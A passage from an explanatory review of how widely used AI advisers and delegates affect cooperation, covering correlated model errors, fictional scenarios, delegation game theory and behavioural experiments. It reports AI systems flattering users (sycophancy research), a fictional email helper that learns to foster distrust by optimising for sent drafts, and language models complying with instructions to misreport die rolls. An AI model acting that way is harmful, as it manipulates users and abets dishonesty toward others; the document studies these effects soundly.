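Chen also shows that such averages can hide the worst case, as they do for the hospitals. In a larger group of 67 models, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

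Forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If an event surprises everyone, all the forecasters' errors point in the same direction, even if they worked independently. The human figures also come from other studies, which used different questions.

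Users could look for advisers that are less alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as between versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate on that test, so a hospital that switched to one for diversity would make more mistakes. Like the drivers, it would be worse off itself, while most of the benefit would go to others.

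Models may be becoming more similar. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement beyond chance was about three times as high between pairs of models from 2026 as between pairs from 2024. But the newer models in that sample were also more often large and closed, so their age may not explain the difference.

These tests all give every model the same questions, but people ask different ones. Two doctors who ask the same chatbot about unrelated patients may well get unrelated mistakes. For most advice, *r* is probably much lower than 0.4. It should be high mainly where many people ask nearly the same thing at the same time, such as which drug to stock or whether to sell shares. But even an *r* of 0.01, across a million decisions, makes the standard deviation 100 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

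Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. In the simulation, 20 firms ranked the same applicants and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people independently, about one applicant in 300 would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around one in five received none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject.

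The same researchers found an effect in the other direction when their simulation limited each firm to one hire. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used one model, because the favourites had several offers to choose from. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but they were also the most accurate, which mattered more to the firms' results.

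### Distrust and mutual reinforcement

Advice can also change the people who take it, and then how they treat one another. The clearest accounts of this are two fictional stories by Critch and Russell, which illustrate how such harm might develop but are not evidence that it has happened.

In "The Cynical Email Helper", a company with more than a billion users adds a feature that drafts replies to emails. Users often don't understand why a draft is worded as it is, so the company has the helper privately explain its reasons. Julia invites a user to a party at eight. The helper suggests accepting but asking to come at nine, and reminds the user of an earlier appointment with Kevin. It adds that the user needn't mention Kevin to Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

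The helper learns from whether users send its drafts. Users send more drafts when the explanation has made them a little nervous, because they feel the helper has got them through a tricky situation. So it gradually learns to give more advice that makes people keep secrets and fear offending each other, though nobody at the company intended this. After some years, much of the population is anxious about writing to others, quick to take offence and too distrustful.

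Each warning looks harmless, and the early ones are mostly unnecessary. But as people become more guarded, plain messages become rare and start to seem rude. Julia is now more likely to be offended, so the warning about her has become good advice. A user who turned the helper off would still be writing to people who are now easily offended, and might do worse than before. The harm is structural because one person who goes back to writing frankly gains little unless the others do too.

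Critch and Russell's fictional company later regrets measuring only how much people used the feature and not asking how they felt about their email. In reality, few of the US adults in Pew's survey said that chatbots affected their happiness or relationships, for better or worse. This is mildly reassuring, but people in the story took years to notice the effect. The mechanism could also work in the other direction. If a helper learned to point out the kindest reading of a message, people might become more trusting, and their trust would then be justified more often.

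The other story, "The Indulging Advice Bot", is about the chatbot that leads groups of friends to leave their jobs and colleges. In its six-month trial, users reported large benefits and almost never regretted using it. An open-source version then spread until more than half of people in their twenties used it regularly. The bot often advised them to get some distance from whatever was causing them stress. A person alone would usually consider quitting only briefly, but when several friends consider it in the same month, quitting starts to feel normal.

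The test missed this because it recruited individuals and not groups of friends. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the bot gets one user in five to consider quitting, compared with 2% of people without it. Suppose also that people who are considering it quit only if at least two of their four closest friends are considering it too. In the trial, where the friends don't have the bot, about one user in 2,000 quits, so a trial with 1,000 users would most likely record nobody quitting. Once all the friends use the same bot, about one user in 28 quits.

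### Adjusting advice to the number of copies

Critch and Russell conclude from stories like this one that the right advice depends on how many copies of a system are giving it. If a bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies each persuade one person to go at the same time, the park is overcrowded. They call a system's ability to adjust its behaviour to the number of copies *scope sensitivity*, and argue that a widely used system should usually act more conservatively.

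To do this, each copy needs to know roughly how many others are running. Critch and Russell think this requires at least a little communication between copies, perhaps through human overseers who limit how far a test version can spread. The indulging advice bot could not have known the number, because people could download it and run it offline. Copies from rival companies also add to the crowd at the park, so a company that counts only its own copies will underestimate the crowd.

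Once the number is known, the adjustment can be simple. If a million people ask where to eat lunch and the park has room for 10,000 more, each copy could recommend the park with a probability of 1%. The same method works on the two roads. If the app tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 drivers, close to 500 take the side road, and the average stays within about a second of 45 minutes. But drivers sent to the highway lose half an hour, so they have a reason to ask again or open another app. People who miss out on the park lose little if there is another pleasant place nearby. Scope sensitivity is easiest where the alternatives are nearly as good, as with the routes in Google's experiment.

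A coin toss would not help the hospitals, because some would get a drug the adviser believes is worse. A scope-sensitive adviser might instead demand stronger evidence before recommending one drug to 100 hospitals than before recommending it to one, or warn each hospital that most of the others are about to stock the same drug. A hospital that received this warning could keep a reserve of another drug.

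## What changes when people delegate the decision itself?

If an AI adviser warns a hospital pharmacist, the pharmacist can still order a second drug as a reserve. If the hospital has delegated its ordering to an AI, the pharmacist may not learn of an order until the boxes arrive. The hospital's stock then depends on the instructions it gave the AI beforehand, and how well those instructions work depends partly on the instructions other hospitals gave their own AIs.

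### From one user to many

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems, and always gives the number of people first.

- *Single/single*: one person relies on one system, such as a traveller whose agent books a flight.
- *Single/multi*: one person relies on several systems, such as a shopkeeper with one agent that buys stock and another that sets prices.
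- *Multi/single*: several people share one system, such as flatmates whose agent runs the heating.
- *Multi/multi*: many people rely on many systems, as in the town where the assistants reserved every table.

An institution can count as one person if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one, though Critch and Krueger don't say how united it must be. Critch and Russell use the same scheme but leave out the single/multi case.

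Single/single delegation is already hard. Critch and Krueger compare it to a chief executive, Alice, handing work to an employee, Bob. Alice has to understand what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his building access if he starts behaving erratically. AI researchers usually call the problem of getting a system to serve its principal *alignment*.

Involving more people creates problems unrelated to obedience. If one flatmate wants 18 degrees and another wants 22, no setting satisfies both. If each has their own agent, one agent may turn up the heating while the other opens the windows. Critch and Russell warn that systems can end up in a prisoner's dilemma like this, each undoing the others' work. Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" because "alignment" becomes ambiguous here. It could mean that each agent serves its own flatmate or that the agents together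 serve the household, and in this example only the first is true.

Single/single delegation also tends not to last. Once a powerful system works for one principal, outsiders want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this tendency the *multiplicity thesis*. If it is right, a company that solves single/single delegation and sells the result creates a multi/multi situation almost at once, before anyone has studied how the copies affect one another. Research on single/single delegation should help with multi/multi delegation, but early deployment can still do harm, and a single/single solution might make competing developers more willing to deploy.

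Perhaps people would cope as they have before, through treaties and institutions. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which came 14 years after scientists discovered the danger to the ozone layer and banned the chemicals responsible. For the pessimistic view, they imagine that ten years from now half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. They don't predict which view is right, but they argue for working on multi/multi delegation before anyone needs it.

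### Perfect control, bad outcome

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) mathematically separates problems of cooperation from problems of control. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the coast road, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the coast road. Control fails if a passenger wants the sea view and the car takes the motorway.

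Now suppose the scores match what both passengers want. Each car scores higher on the motorway whether the other car takes it too (3 against 2) or not (6 against 0), so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would average 4. This is a failure of cooperation, and making each car follow its passenger's wishes more closely wouldn't fix it.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a loss can be almost total. They measure the loss as a share of the gap between everyone getting their lowest payoff and an ideal in which everyone gets their highest at once. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, each player loses 2 out of a possible 5, or 40%, when both defect instead of cooperating. If the payoffs were 100 for mutual cooperation and 101 for defecting against a cooperator, with the others unchanged, perfectly obedient delegates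 would still both defect, and each player would lose 99 out of 101, or 98%. The proof establishes that such games exist but not how common they are.

In the same model, principals in small, randomly generated games did better on average when either control or cooperation improved. But even perfect control and perfect cooperation guarantee only a Pareto-efficient outcome, which may heavily favour one principal.

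### Instructions that change what others do

In all these cases, the principals want delegates that share their goals. But a principal can sometimes do better through *strategic delegation*, which means giving a delegate different goals from its own in order to change how others respond.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by being unable to give way, for instance by sending an agent who has no authority to make concessions. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), applied similar reasoning to companies. An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about sales.

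Suppose firms A and B make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If B makes 30 units, A's profit is its output times (60 minus its output), which is highest when A also makes 30. The same is true for B, so when the owners decide for themselves, each firm makes 30 units. The price is 40 and each firm earns a profit of 900.

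Now A's owner hands the decision to an AI delegate and tells it to value each unit sold at an extra 22.5. The owner doesn't receive this bonus, which exists only in the delegate's instructions. The delegate will now produce more than the owner would have, whatever B does. B's owner can see this and knows that A's extra output will lower the price, so B's best reply is to produce less. The outputs settle at 45 for A and 22.5 for B. A's owner earns 1,012.5 in real money, and B's earns 506.25.

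B's owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the bonus that is best given the other's, both choose 18, and each firm makes 36 units and earns 648.

| Bonus per unit | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| A: 22.5, B: none | 45 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 | 2,278 |
| Both: 18 | 36 | 36 | 28 | 648 | 648 | 2,592 |

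Each delegate did exactly what it was told, yet both owners are worse off than before they delegated. Neither owner can fix this alone. If B's owner dropped the bonus while A's owner kept it, B's profit would fall from 648 to 576.

The last column shows the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Compared with the first row, the two owners together lose 504 and the buyers gain 792. This is a cooperation failure between the principals, but society as a whole gains 288.

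If the owners could coordinate their instructions, they might tell both delegates to treat each unit sold as a loss of 22.5. Each firm would then make 22.5 units and earn 1,012.5, while the buyers' gain would shrink to 1,012.5. This would be collusion, even though the delegates never communicated with each other.

The result also depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that the owners' incentive reverses when firms with somewhat different products set prices instead of quantities. When one firm keeps its price high, its rival gains by raising its own, so each owner wants a manager who is less eager to sell. Both firms can then earn more than if the owners had set the prices themselves, because buyers pay higher prices.

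### A dispute in which nobody else gains

Two traders own a shipment of peaches worth $10,000, and the port will release it only once they agree on how to divide the money. If they bargain in person, they settle on $5,000 each. Suppose one of them sends a delegate that cannot accept less than $8,000. The other trader knows this and accepts $2,000 because it is better than nothing. If both traders send such delegates, the delegates cannot agree and the peaches rot. Again each delegate obeys perfectly, but this time no buyer gets a bargain, and the people who would have eaten the peaches lose as well.

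If one trader sees that the other's instructions are already fixed, giving way is the best response, so each has a reason to commit first. Hammond and colleagues mention the danger of such a "commitment race", in which parties make incompatible commitments.

If the traders choose their instructions at the same moment, neither knows who will yield. Let *p* be the chance that the other trader sends a tough delegate. A tough delegate then earns $8,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, and a flexible one earns $5,000 − $3,000*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.6. If each trader randomly sends a tough delegate with that probability, neither can gain by changing. Both delegates are then tough 36% of the time, and those shipments rot. Each trader averages $3,200, instead of the $5,000 each would earn if both delegates were flexible.

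### Secret or changeable instructions

Both examples assume that the other side can see the instructions and that the principal cannot change them. In the market example, A's owner gained only because B cut production in response to the bonus, which B could not have done without knowing about it. If B kept making 30 units, A's delegate would make 41.25, the price would fall to 28.75, and A's owner would earn about 773 instead of 900. A secret bonus therefore lowers the profit of the owner who sets it, so when instructions are secret, both owners do best without one and each firm makes 30 units again.

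A visible bonus is no better if A's owner can cancel it. If B believed in the bonus and made 22.5 units, A's owner could secretly tell the delegate to maximise profit instead, make 33.75 units and earn about 1,139. B's owner can work this out too, so announcing the bonus has no effect.

In the peach example, secrecy removes the benefit of a hard line but leaves some of the danger. A trader who doesn't know that the other delegate can't accept less than $8,000 may think it is bluffing and hold out for more. By the time the trader realizes it wasn't bluffing, the peaches may have spoiled.

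It is uncertain how far real AI delegates meet the two conditions. Hammond and colleagues point out that other agents could in theory read a delegate's code, or run the same code on test cases to predict what it will do. This would make an AI delegate's goals more visible than a human manager's. But they say mutual code-reading has no practical uses yet, and an owner might claim to run one agent while running another. An owner can also usually rewrite a delegate's instructions in seconds. Strategic delegation should therefore matter most where something outside the owner's control, such as a contract or a regulator, publicly fixes the instructions, or where rivals can infer them from long experience.

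### Distance, speed and lost signals

A principal may behave differently through a delegate even without a strategic plan. A landlord who evicts a family in person knows what he is doing, but if he tells a delegate to raise the building's returns by 10%, the delegate may choose the eviction and the landlord never has to picture the family. This gap between a person and the harm they cause is often called *moral distance*.

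Guilt can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma just as a fine can, if defecting feels as bad as losing 3. If delegation reduces that guilt to 0.5, defecting yields 4.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 0. Defection is then dominant again, even though the player's principles haven't changed.

People have always been able to hire others to do unpleasant things, but a human delegate may refuse or ask awkward questions. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, expect AI delegates to increase dishonesty, partly because developers currently design them to please the user. They draw on experiments in which delegation made dishonesty more likely. AI delegates do refuse some requests, but they have little reason to refuse an instruction to raise returns by 10%, because it doesn't explicitly ask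 for anything dishonest.

Delegates can act so fast that people have no time to change their minds. Suppose two manufacturers buy parts from each other on credit, and each has told its delegate to cut the other's credit by 10% whenever its own is cut. A clerical error triggers the first cut. After 20 rounds, each credit line is down to about 12% of its original level. The owners have nearly three weeks to notice and phone each other if there is one round a day, but only two seconds if there are ten rounds a second.

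The owners could slow their delegates down, but competition discourages this. Hammond and colleagues note that it has already pushed firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people who oversee them. In Critch and Russell's story, automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they close deals sooner. A firm that insists on a day's pause might therefore lose trading partners as well as time.

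A chance to intervene is also not always enough. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it and did not intervene.

Finally, delegates may lack the informal signals people use to repair cooperation. Someone who breaks an arrangement by mistake can look embarrassed, apologise or offer a favour. Suppose two delegates without such signals play the original prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each copying the other's previous move. They cooperate and get 3 each per round until A's delegate defects by mistake. In the next round, B's delegate copies the defection while A's copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting and average 2.5 each per round. If another mistake makes both defect in the same round, they keep defecting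 and get 1 each per round until a further mistake breaks the pattern.

A believable apology after the first mistake would have prevented all this. Delegates that use language can apologise, but the other side has less reason to believe them. A person's apology is believable partly because embarrassment is hard to fake and because someone who apologises every week soon loses credibility. An AI agent's principal can discard it and start a new one under another name, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues expect such agents to inspire little trust by default. It is hard to say how much cooperation now depends on these signals. It probably varies a great deal, and a couple sharing a flat would rely on them more than two banks settling a payment.

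### What delegation makes easier

Human signals don't always help cooperation, since people also sulk and retaliate. Han and colleagues suggest that delegation can commit people to a plan, so they don't abandon it in response to what others do. This may explain why groups in some experiments cooperated better through delegates.

A commitment can also make a promise believable. Suppose a householder won't pay a builder in advance, and the builder won't start without the money. A delegate could hold the payment and release it once an inspection shows the roof is watertight. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to be able to act on much more complex conditions, which could help where a contract can't foresee everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, both principals could use delegates that cooperate only if the other delegate is bound by the same rule. Each principal then gets 3, and one who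 withdrew would get 1.

AI delegates might also keep secrets better than people. Two companies considering a merger need to compare their finances, but each fears how the other will use the figures if the deal falls through. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, whereas people can't reliably forget at will.

Unusual instructions can also help both sides. Hammond and colleagues cite a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that principals can sometimes give their agents goals different from their own and be sure that nobody ends up worse off. For example, the two traders might tell their delegates to bargain exactly as if a deadlock would destroy the peaches, but to sell the peaches at a discount if they deadlock. The delegates would deadlock just as often, but the traders would lose less each time.

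The power to commit can also make threats more effective. Victims of ransomware, software that locks their data until they pay, are more likely to pay if the criminal can prove that payment will restore the data. A commitment is often believable only if no person can cancel it. Hammond and colleagues warn that this gives people a reason to delegate in the very situations where they may later need to intervene, such as when a warning system raises a false alarm.

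Perhaps the most ordinary benefit is that bargaining takes less effort and money. Suppose a trumpeter would pay up to $50 a month to practise until ten in the evening, and her neighbour would accept this for as little as $20. A deal would leave them $30 better off together, but neither wants to spend an awkward evening haggling. Their delegates could settle on $35 a month, with the negotiation costing only a few cents. They could do the same for parking spaces, shared fences and thousands of other small matters that people now leave unsettled.

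But the effort of bargaining also holds back some demands. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes work only because people are limited in number and ability. If complaining takes as little effort as making a deal, the neighbour's delegate could object to every party, barbecue and barking dog in the street, and the other delegates would have to respond.

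## What do experiments with people who use AI advisers and delegates show?

Economists test theories of cooperation by paying people to play games in which their earnings depend on one another's choices. To study AI, they give some players an AI adviser or delegate, or tell them that someone else has one, and compare their choices with those of people who play without AI.

### Advice in a shared emergency

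Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people for 307 online games about an imaginary flood. Each game started with five players and lasted five rounds. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. Five players needed a total of 30 tokens in the fund to prevent the flood. If they succeeded, they kept the tokens they had not put in. If they fell short, there was an 80% chance that the flood came and they all lost their remaining tokens for that round. Researchers call this a *collective-risk game*.

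If all five players pay six tokens, each keeps four. If nobody pays, each has a one-in-five chance of keeping ten, or two tokens on average, so the group does better by preventing the flood. But a player who expects the others to pay 30 without him does best by paying nothing. If several players reason this way in the same round, the group will probably lose everything.

In some groups, players chose a contribution, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The researchers instructed the assistant to encourage either higher or lower contributions. One version of each assistant also tailored its arguments to how the player had divided money with a stranger in an earlier test. Other groups received no advice or saw only a fixed message in favour of contributing more.

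| Advice | Rounds won out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants helped groups win about half a round more per game, while the selfish ones led them to win 1.2 to 1.7 fewer. The cooperative effect faded after the first round, but the selfish effect remained significant throughout the game. The threshold magnified small changes in contributions. Players with the tailored selfish assistant contributed only 14% less than players without advice, but their groups won 46% fewer rounds.

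The selfish assistant had instructions to maximise each player's own earnings, yet its tailored version left players with 28% less money than those who had no advice. A single player using it might have profited from the others' contributions, but everyone in the group had the same assistant. This resembles the drivers who all took the side road, except that the driving app was accurate, whereas the researchers told the selfish assistant to play down the risk of a flood.

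Groups without advice already won 3.75 rounds out of five, so good advice could add at most 1.25 rounds, while bad advice could reduce wins by much more. The selfish assistant also typically suggested cutting a contribution by two or three tokens, whereas the cooperative one suggested adding about one. These differences make it premature to conclude that people are easier to talk out of cooperation than into it. Still, players objected more often to suggestions that they pay more. When the assistant suggested paying less, they tended to discuss how far they could cut their contribution before the group missed the threshold.

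Only the selfish assistants affected players who had shared generously in the earlier test. The tailored cooperative assistant significantly raised contributions among the more self-interested players. Møller and colleagues note that many earlier experiments found that AI did little or nothing to increase cooperation, perhaps because those systems mostly supplied information and did not try to persuade.

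### Advice about a quarrel

A familiar problem with chatbots is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic advice about conflicts with another person. Participants who received sycophantic advice were 28% less willing to repair the conflict when the chat was hypothetical, and 10% less willing when they chatted with the AI live.

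The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and considered their perspective less often, which may explain the effect. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. The fictional email helper that made its users distrustful got worse in the same way, by learning from what people liked.

The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they do when they next meet the person they quarrelled with. It also compared one kind of AI with another, and friends can be sycophantic too, so the result doesn't establish that asking a chatbot makes people less forgiving than asking a friend.

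### Knowing that others may have advice

Advice can also affect people who never ask for it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, ran an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool. They mainly compared 81 people who knew that nobody in their group could use AI with 80 who could not use it themselves but knew that some group members might.

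Everyone played two games in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. In a *public goods game*, each token put in the common pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the group got back 1.6 but the giver got only 0.4. Each player earned 32 if all four gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything, yet a selfish player would do best by giving nothing, whatever the others did.

The *weakest-link game* has the same two totals as the public goods game, 32 and 20, but the payout depends on the smallest contribution in the group. If three players give 20 and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with nothing and the fourth keeps 20. Nobody gains by giving less than the others, so the only reason to hold back is fear that someone else will. This makes the game a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma like the public goods game.

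Atella-Suri and Kube expected the possibility of AI use to reduce contributions in the public goods game but increase them in the weakest-link game, where AI advice might help people see more clearly that high contributions pay. Contributions fell in both, from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens (22%) in the public goods game and from 12.62 to 10.4 (18%) in the weakest-link game. The paper reports drops of 29% and 21% because it uses the lower number as the base. Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI, at 5 on an 11-point scale compared with 6.2.

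If AI had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up by chance in about 4% and 3% of such experiments, so the evidence is moderate. All participants played the games in the same order and with the same group, so pessimism from the first game may have carried over to the second.

Most participants in both sets were *conditional cooperators*, who give more when others give more. Low expectations therefore reduce giving, because even a player who would gladly match a generous group gives less if she expects little from the others.

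### Bargaining through a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people both kinds of AI help in a trading game. Participants played in groups of three and held coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Because players valued the colours differently, a swap could make both sides richer.

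Each participant played three games, each with a different AI assistant. In one, an adviser recommended a move. In another, a "coach" commented on the move the player had drafted. In the third, a delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the assistant or act alone. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When asked which version they would want in future, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 21% chose no AI, 19% chose the delegate and 15% chose the coach. But groups did best when they had access to the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points to this, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

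The paper's abstract describes the delegate's effect as significant, but that depends on whether one corrects for the number of tests. If access to the delegate made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5%. However, the researchers tested three kinds of help, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. A standard correction for this raises the figure to 10%. The comparison with the earlier study adds some further doubt, although the rules and the pay were the same.

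Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a *human filter*. A delegate's offer reaches the other players without a person changing it, whereas people ignored the adviser's recommendations, changed them, or didn't ask for any. They made about half of all proposals without AI. When they did ask the adviser for a proposal, they altered it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of players changed their offer after hearing from the coach, and they kept their original decision on whether to accept someone else's offer 96% of the time. People seem to prefer modest, even swaps, such as one chip for one, which feel fair but leave some of the possible gain unused.

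The filter is well documented, but it doesn't explain the gap between adviser and delegate very well. Players accepted almost the same number of AI offers in the adviser and delegate games (158 and 160), and those offers created nearly the same joint gain per trade (3.20 and 3.29). The difference was larger for offers that people made without AI, which created 2.68 per trade in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games.

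One possible reason is that the delegates' bolder offers improved trading for everyone. Players who never used the delegate for a proposal gained 21.6% more, on average, than players in the earlier study without AI. This would be a positive externality, the opposite of the delay that each driver on the side road causes the others. But the figure is even less certain than the group result, with a 5% probability of arising by chance before correction and 16% after. People also chose whether to delegate, so the best bargainers may have preferred to play alone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that people who ignored the adviser had no such gain, even though the adviser games contained just as many good AI offers.

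The experiment also had a practical flaw that favoured the delegate. The AI took about ten seconds to respond and each turn lasted only a minute, so players with an adviser had less time to think about its recommendation and may have skipped it for that reason.

### Asking a delegate to cheat

People who filter an AI's suggestions can also stop bad ones. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people instead hand an AI a task that rewards lying. Participants watched ten die rolls in private, reported the results, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting earns about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six earns 60.

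When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each result, such as "if the die shows two, report two".
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

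These figures come from a study of 597 people. In a second study of 801 people, they were almost the same among those who chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to ask for it explicitly. The landlord who asks for 10% higher returns and never mentions an eviction can likewise claim not to have asked for one.

The figure for the dial may somewhat overstate how dishonest people were. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random had a one-in-seven chance of being counted as honest. But the overall pattern held when the researchers compared the reported rolls directly.

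In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. But when the instructions called for reporting a six every time, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overwhelmingly complied. Adding a strongly worded ban on cheating in this particular task to the user's instructions worked better than other safeguards, but it usually reduced the cheating without ending it, and it would be hard to write such a ban for every task.

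An employee who refuses to falsify a report protects people the employer may never think about. If AI delegates take over such work and comply where employees would have refused, dishonesty could increase even if people request it no more often than before.

### Delegates and the common fund

Delegation has had better results in collective-risk games. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people behave more prosocially when they act through artificial agents. The commitment to a plan that Han and colleagues describe may explain this.

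This result was not obvious. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to pick a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick agents who would give the least away. It also cites March's survey of more than 90 experiments, in which people generally behaved more selfishly when computer players were present.

But good intentions don't guarantee that the group reaches its target. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, found that the delegates people program can be accurate but imprecise. Precision matters a great deal when there is a threshold. Suppose five people in the flood game program delegates that contribute six tokens on average, but sometimes five and sometimes seven. Whenever more delegates contribute five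 than seven, the group falls short, and a total of 29 tokens carries the same 80% risk as zero.

### Meeting someone else's delegate

Delegation also affects the people who interact with the AI delegate. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT could take over one player's decision. That player still received the money, so anyone who cooperated less with ChatGPT was reducing a person's earnings.

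| What the other player did | A person decides | ChatGPT decides for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In a *stag hunt*, both players do best if they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who doesn't cooperate. The drop in this game and in the coordination game suggests that people cared less about a partner with a delegate and also found it harder to predict what the partner would do. In a survey after the games, participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and were less concerned about equality when AI made the partner's decision.

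The researchers also tested a version of ChatGPT personalised using the partner's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. People thought this version represented the partner better, but they didn't treat it any better.

The drop in cooperation disappeared when players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided. They cooperated about as much as they did with a human partner, even though they expected others to delegate often. Players delegated slightly more often when nobody would know they had done so, 41% of the time compared with 38%.

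This is hard to reconcile with the Bonn experiment, where the mere possibility that others might use AI lowered contributions. The results may differ because the Bonn participants faced three other people instead of one, or because the instructions drew their attention to the possibility that others had help they were denied. The Bonn comparison also involved only 161 people, so its result is more likely to be due to chance.

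### Why the results point both ways

The instructions given to an AI explain part of the disagreement. Møller and colleagues produced opposite effects in the same game by changing what they told the assistant to promote, and in the die-roll task a ban reduced cheating. Even without special instructions, a model may tend to give one kind of advice. Atella-Suri and Kube described their games to two chatbots 100 times each and asked for advice. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing 81 times, while Gemini recommended giving everything 95 times. A group's success could therefore depend on which chatbot its members use.

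Two experiments in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) suggest that negotiators also get less when others think they are AI. In the experiments, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and a deal needed only two of the three players. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI on the screen. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they began by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as a person's delegate, which suggests that someone who sends an AI to negotiate may get less even if the AI bargains just as well as they would.

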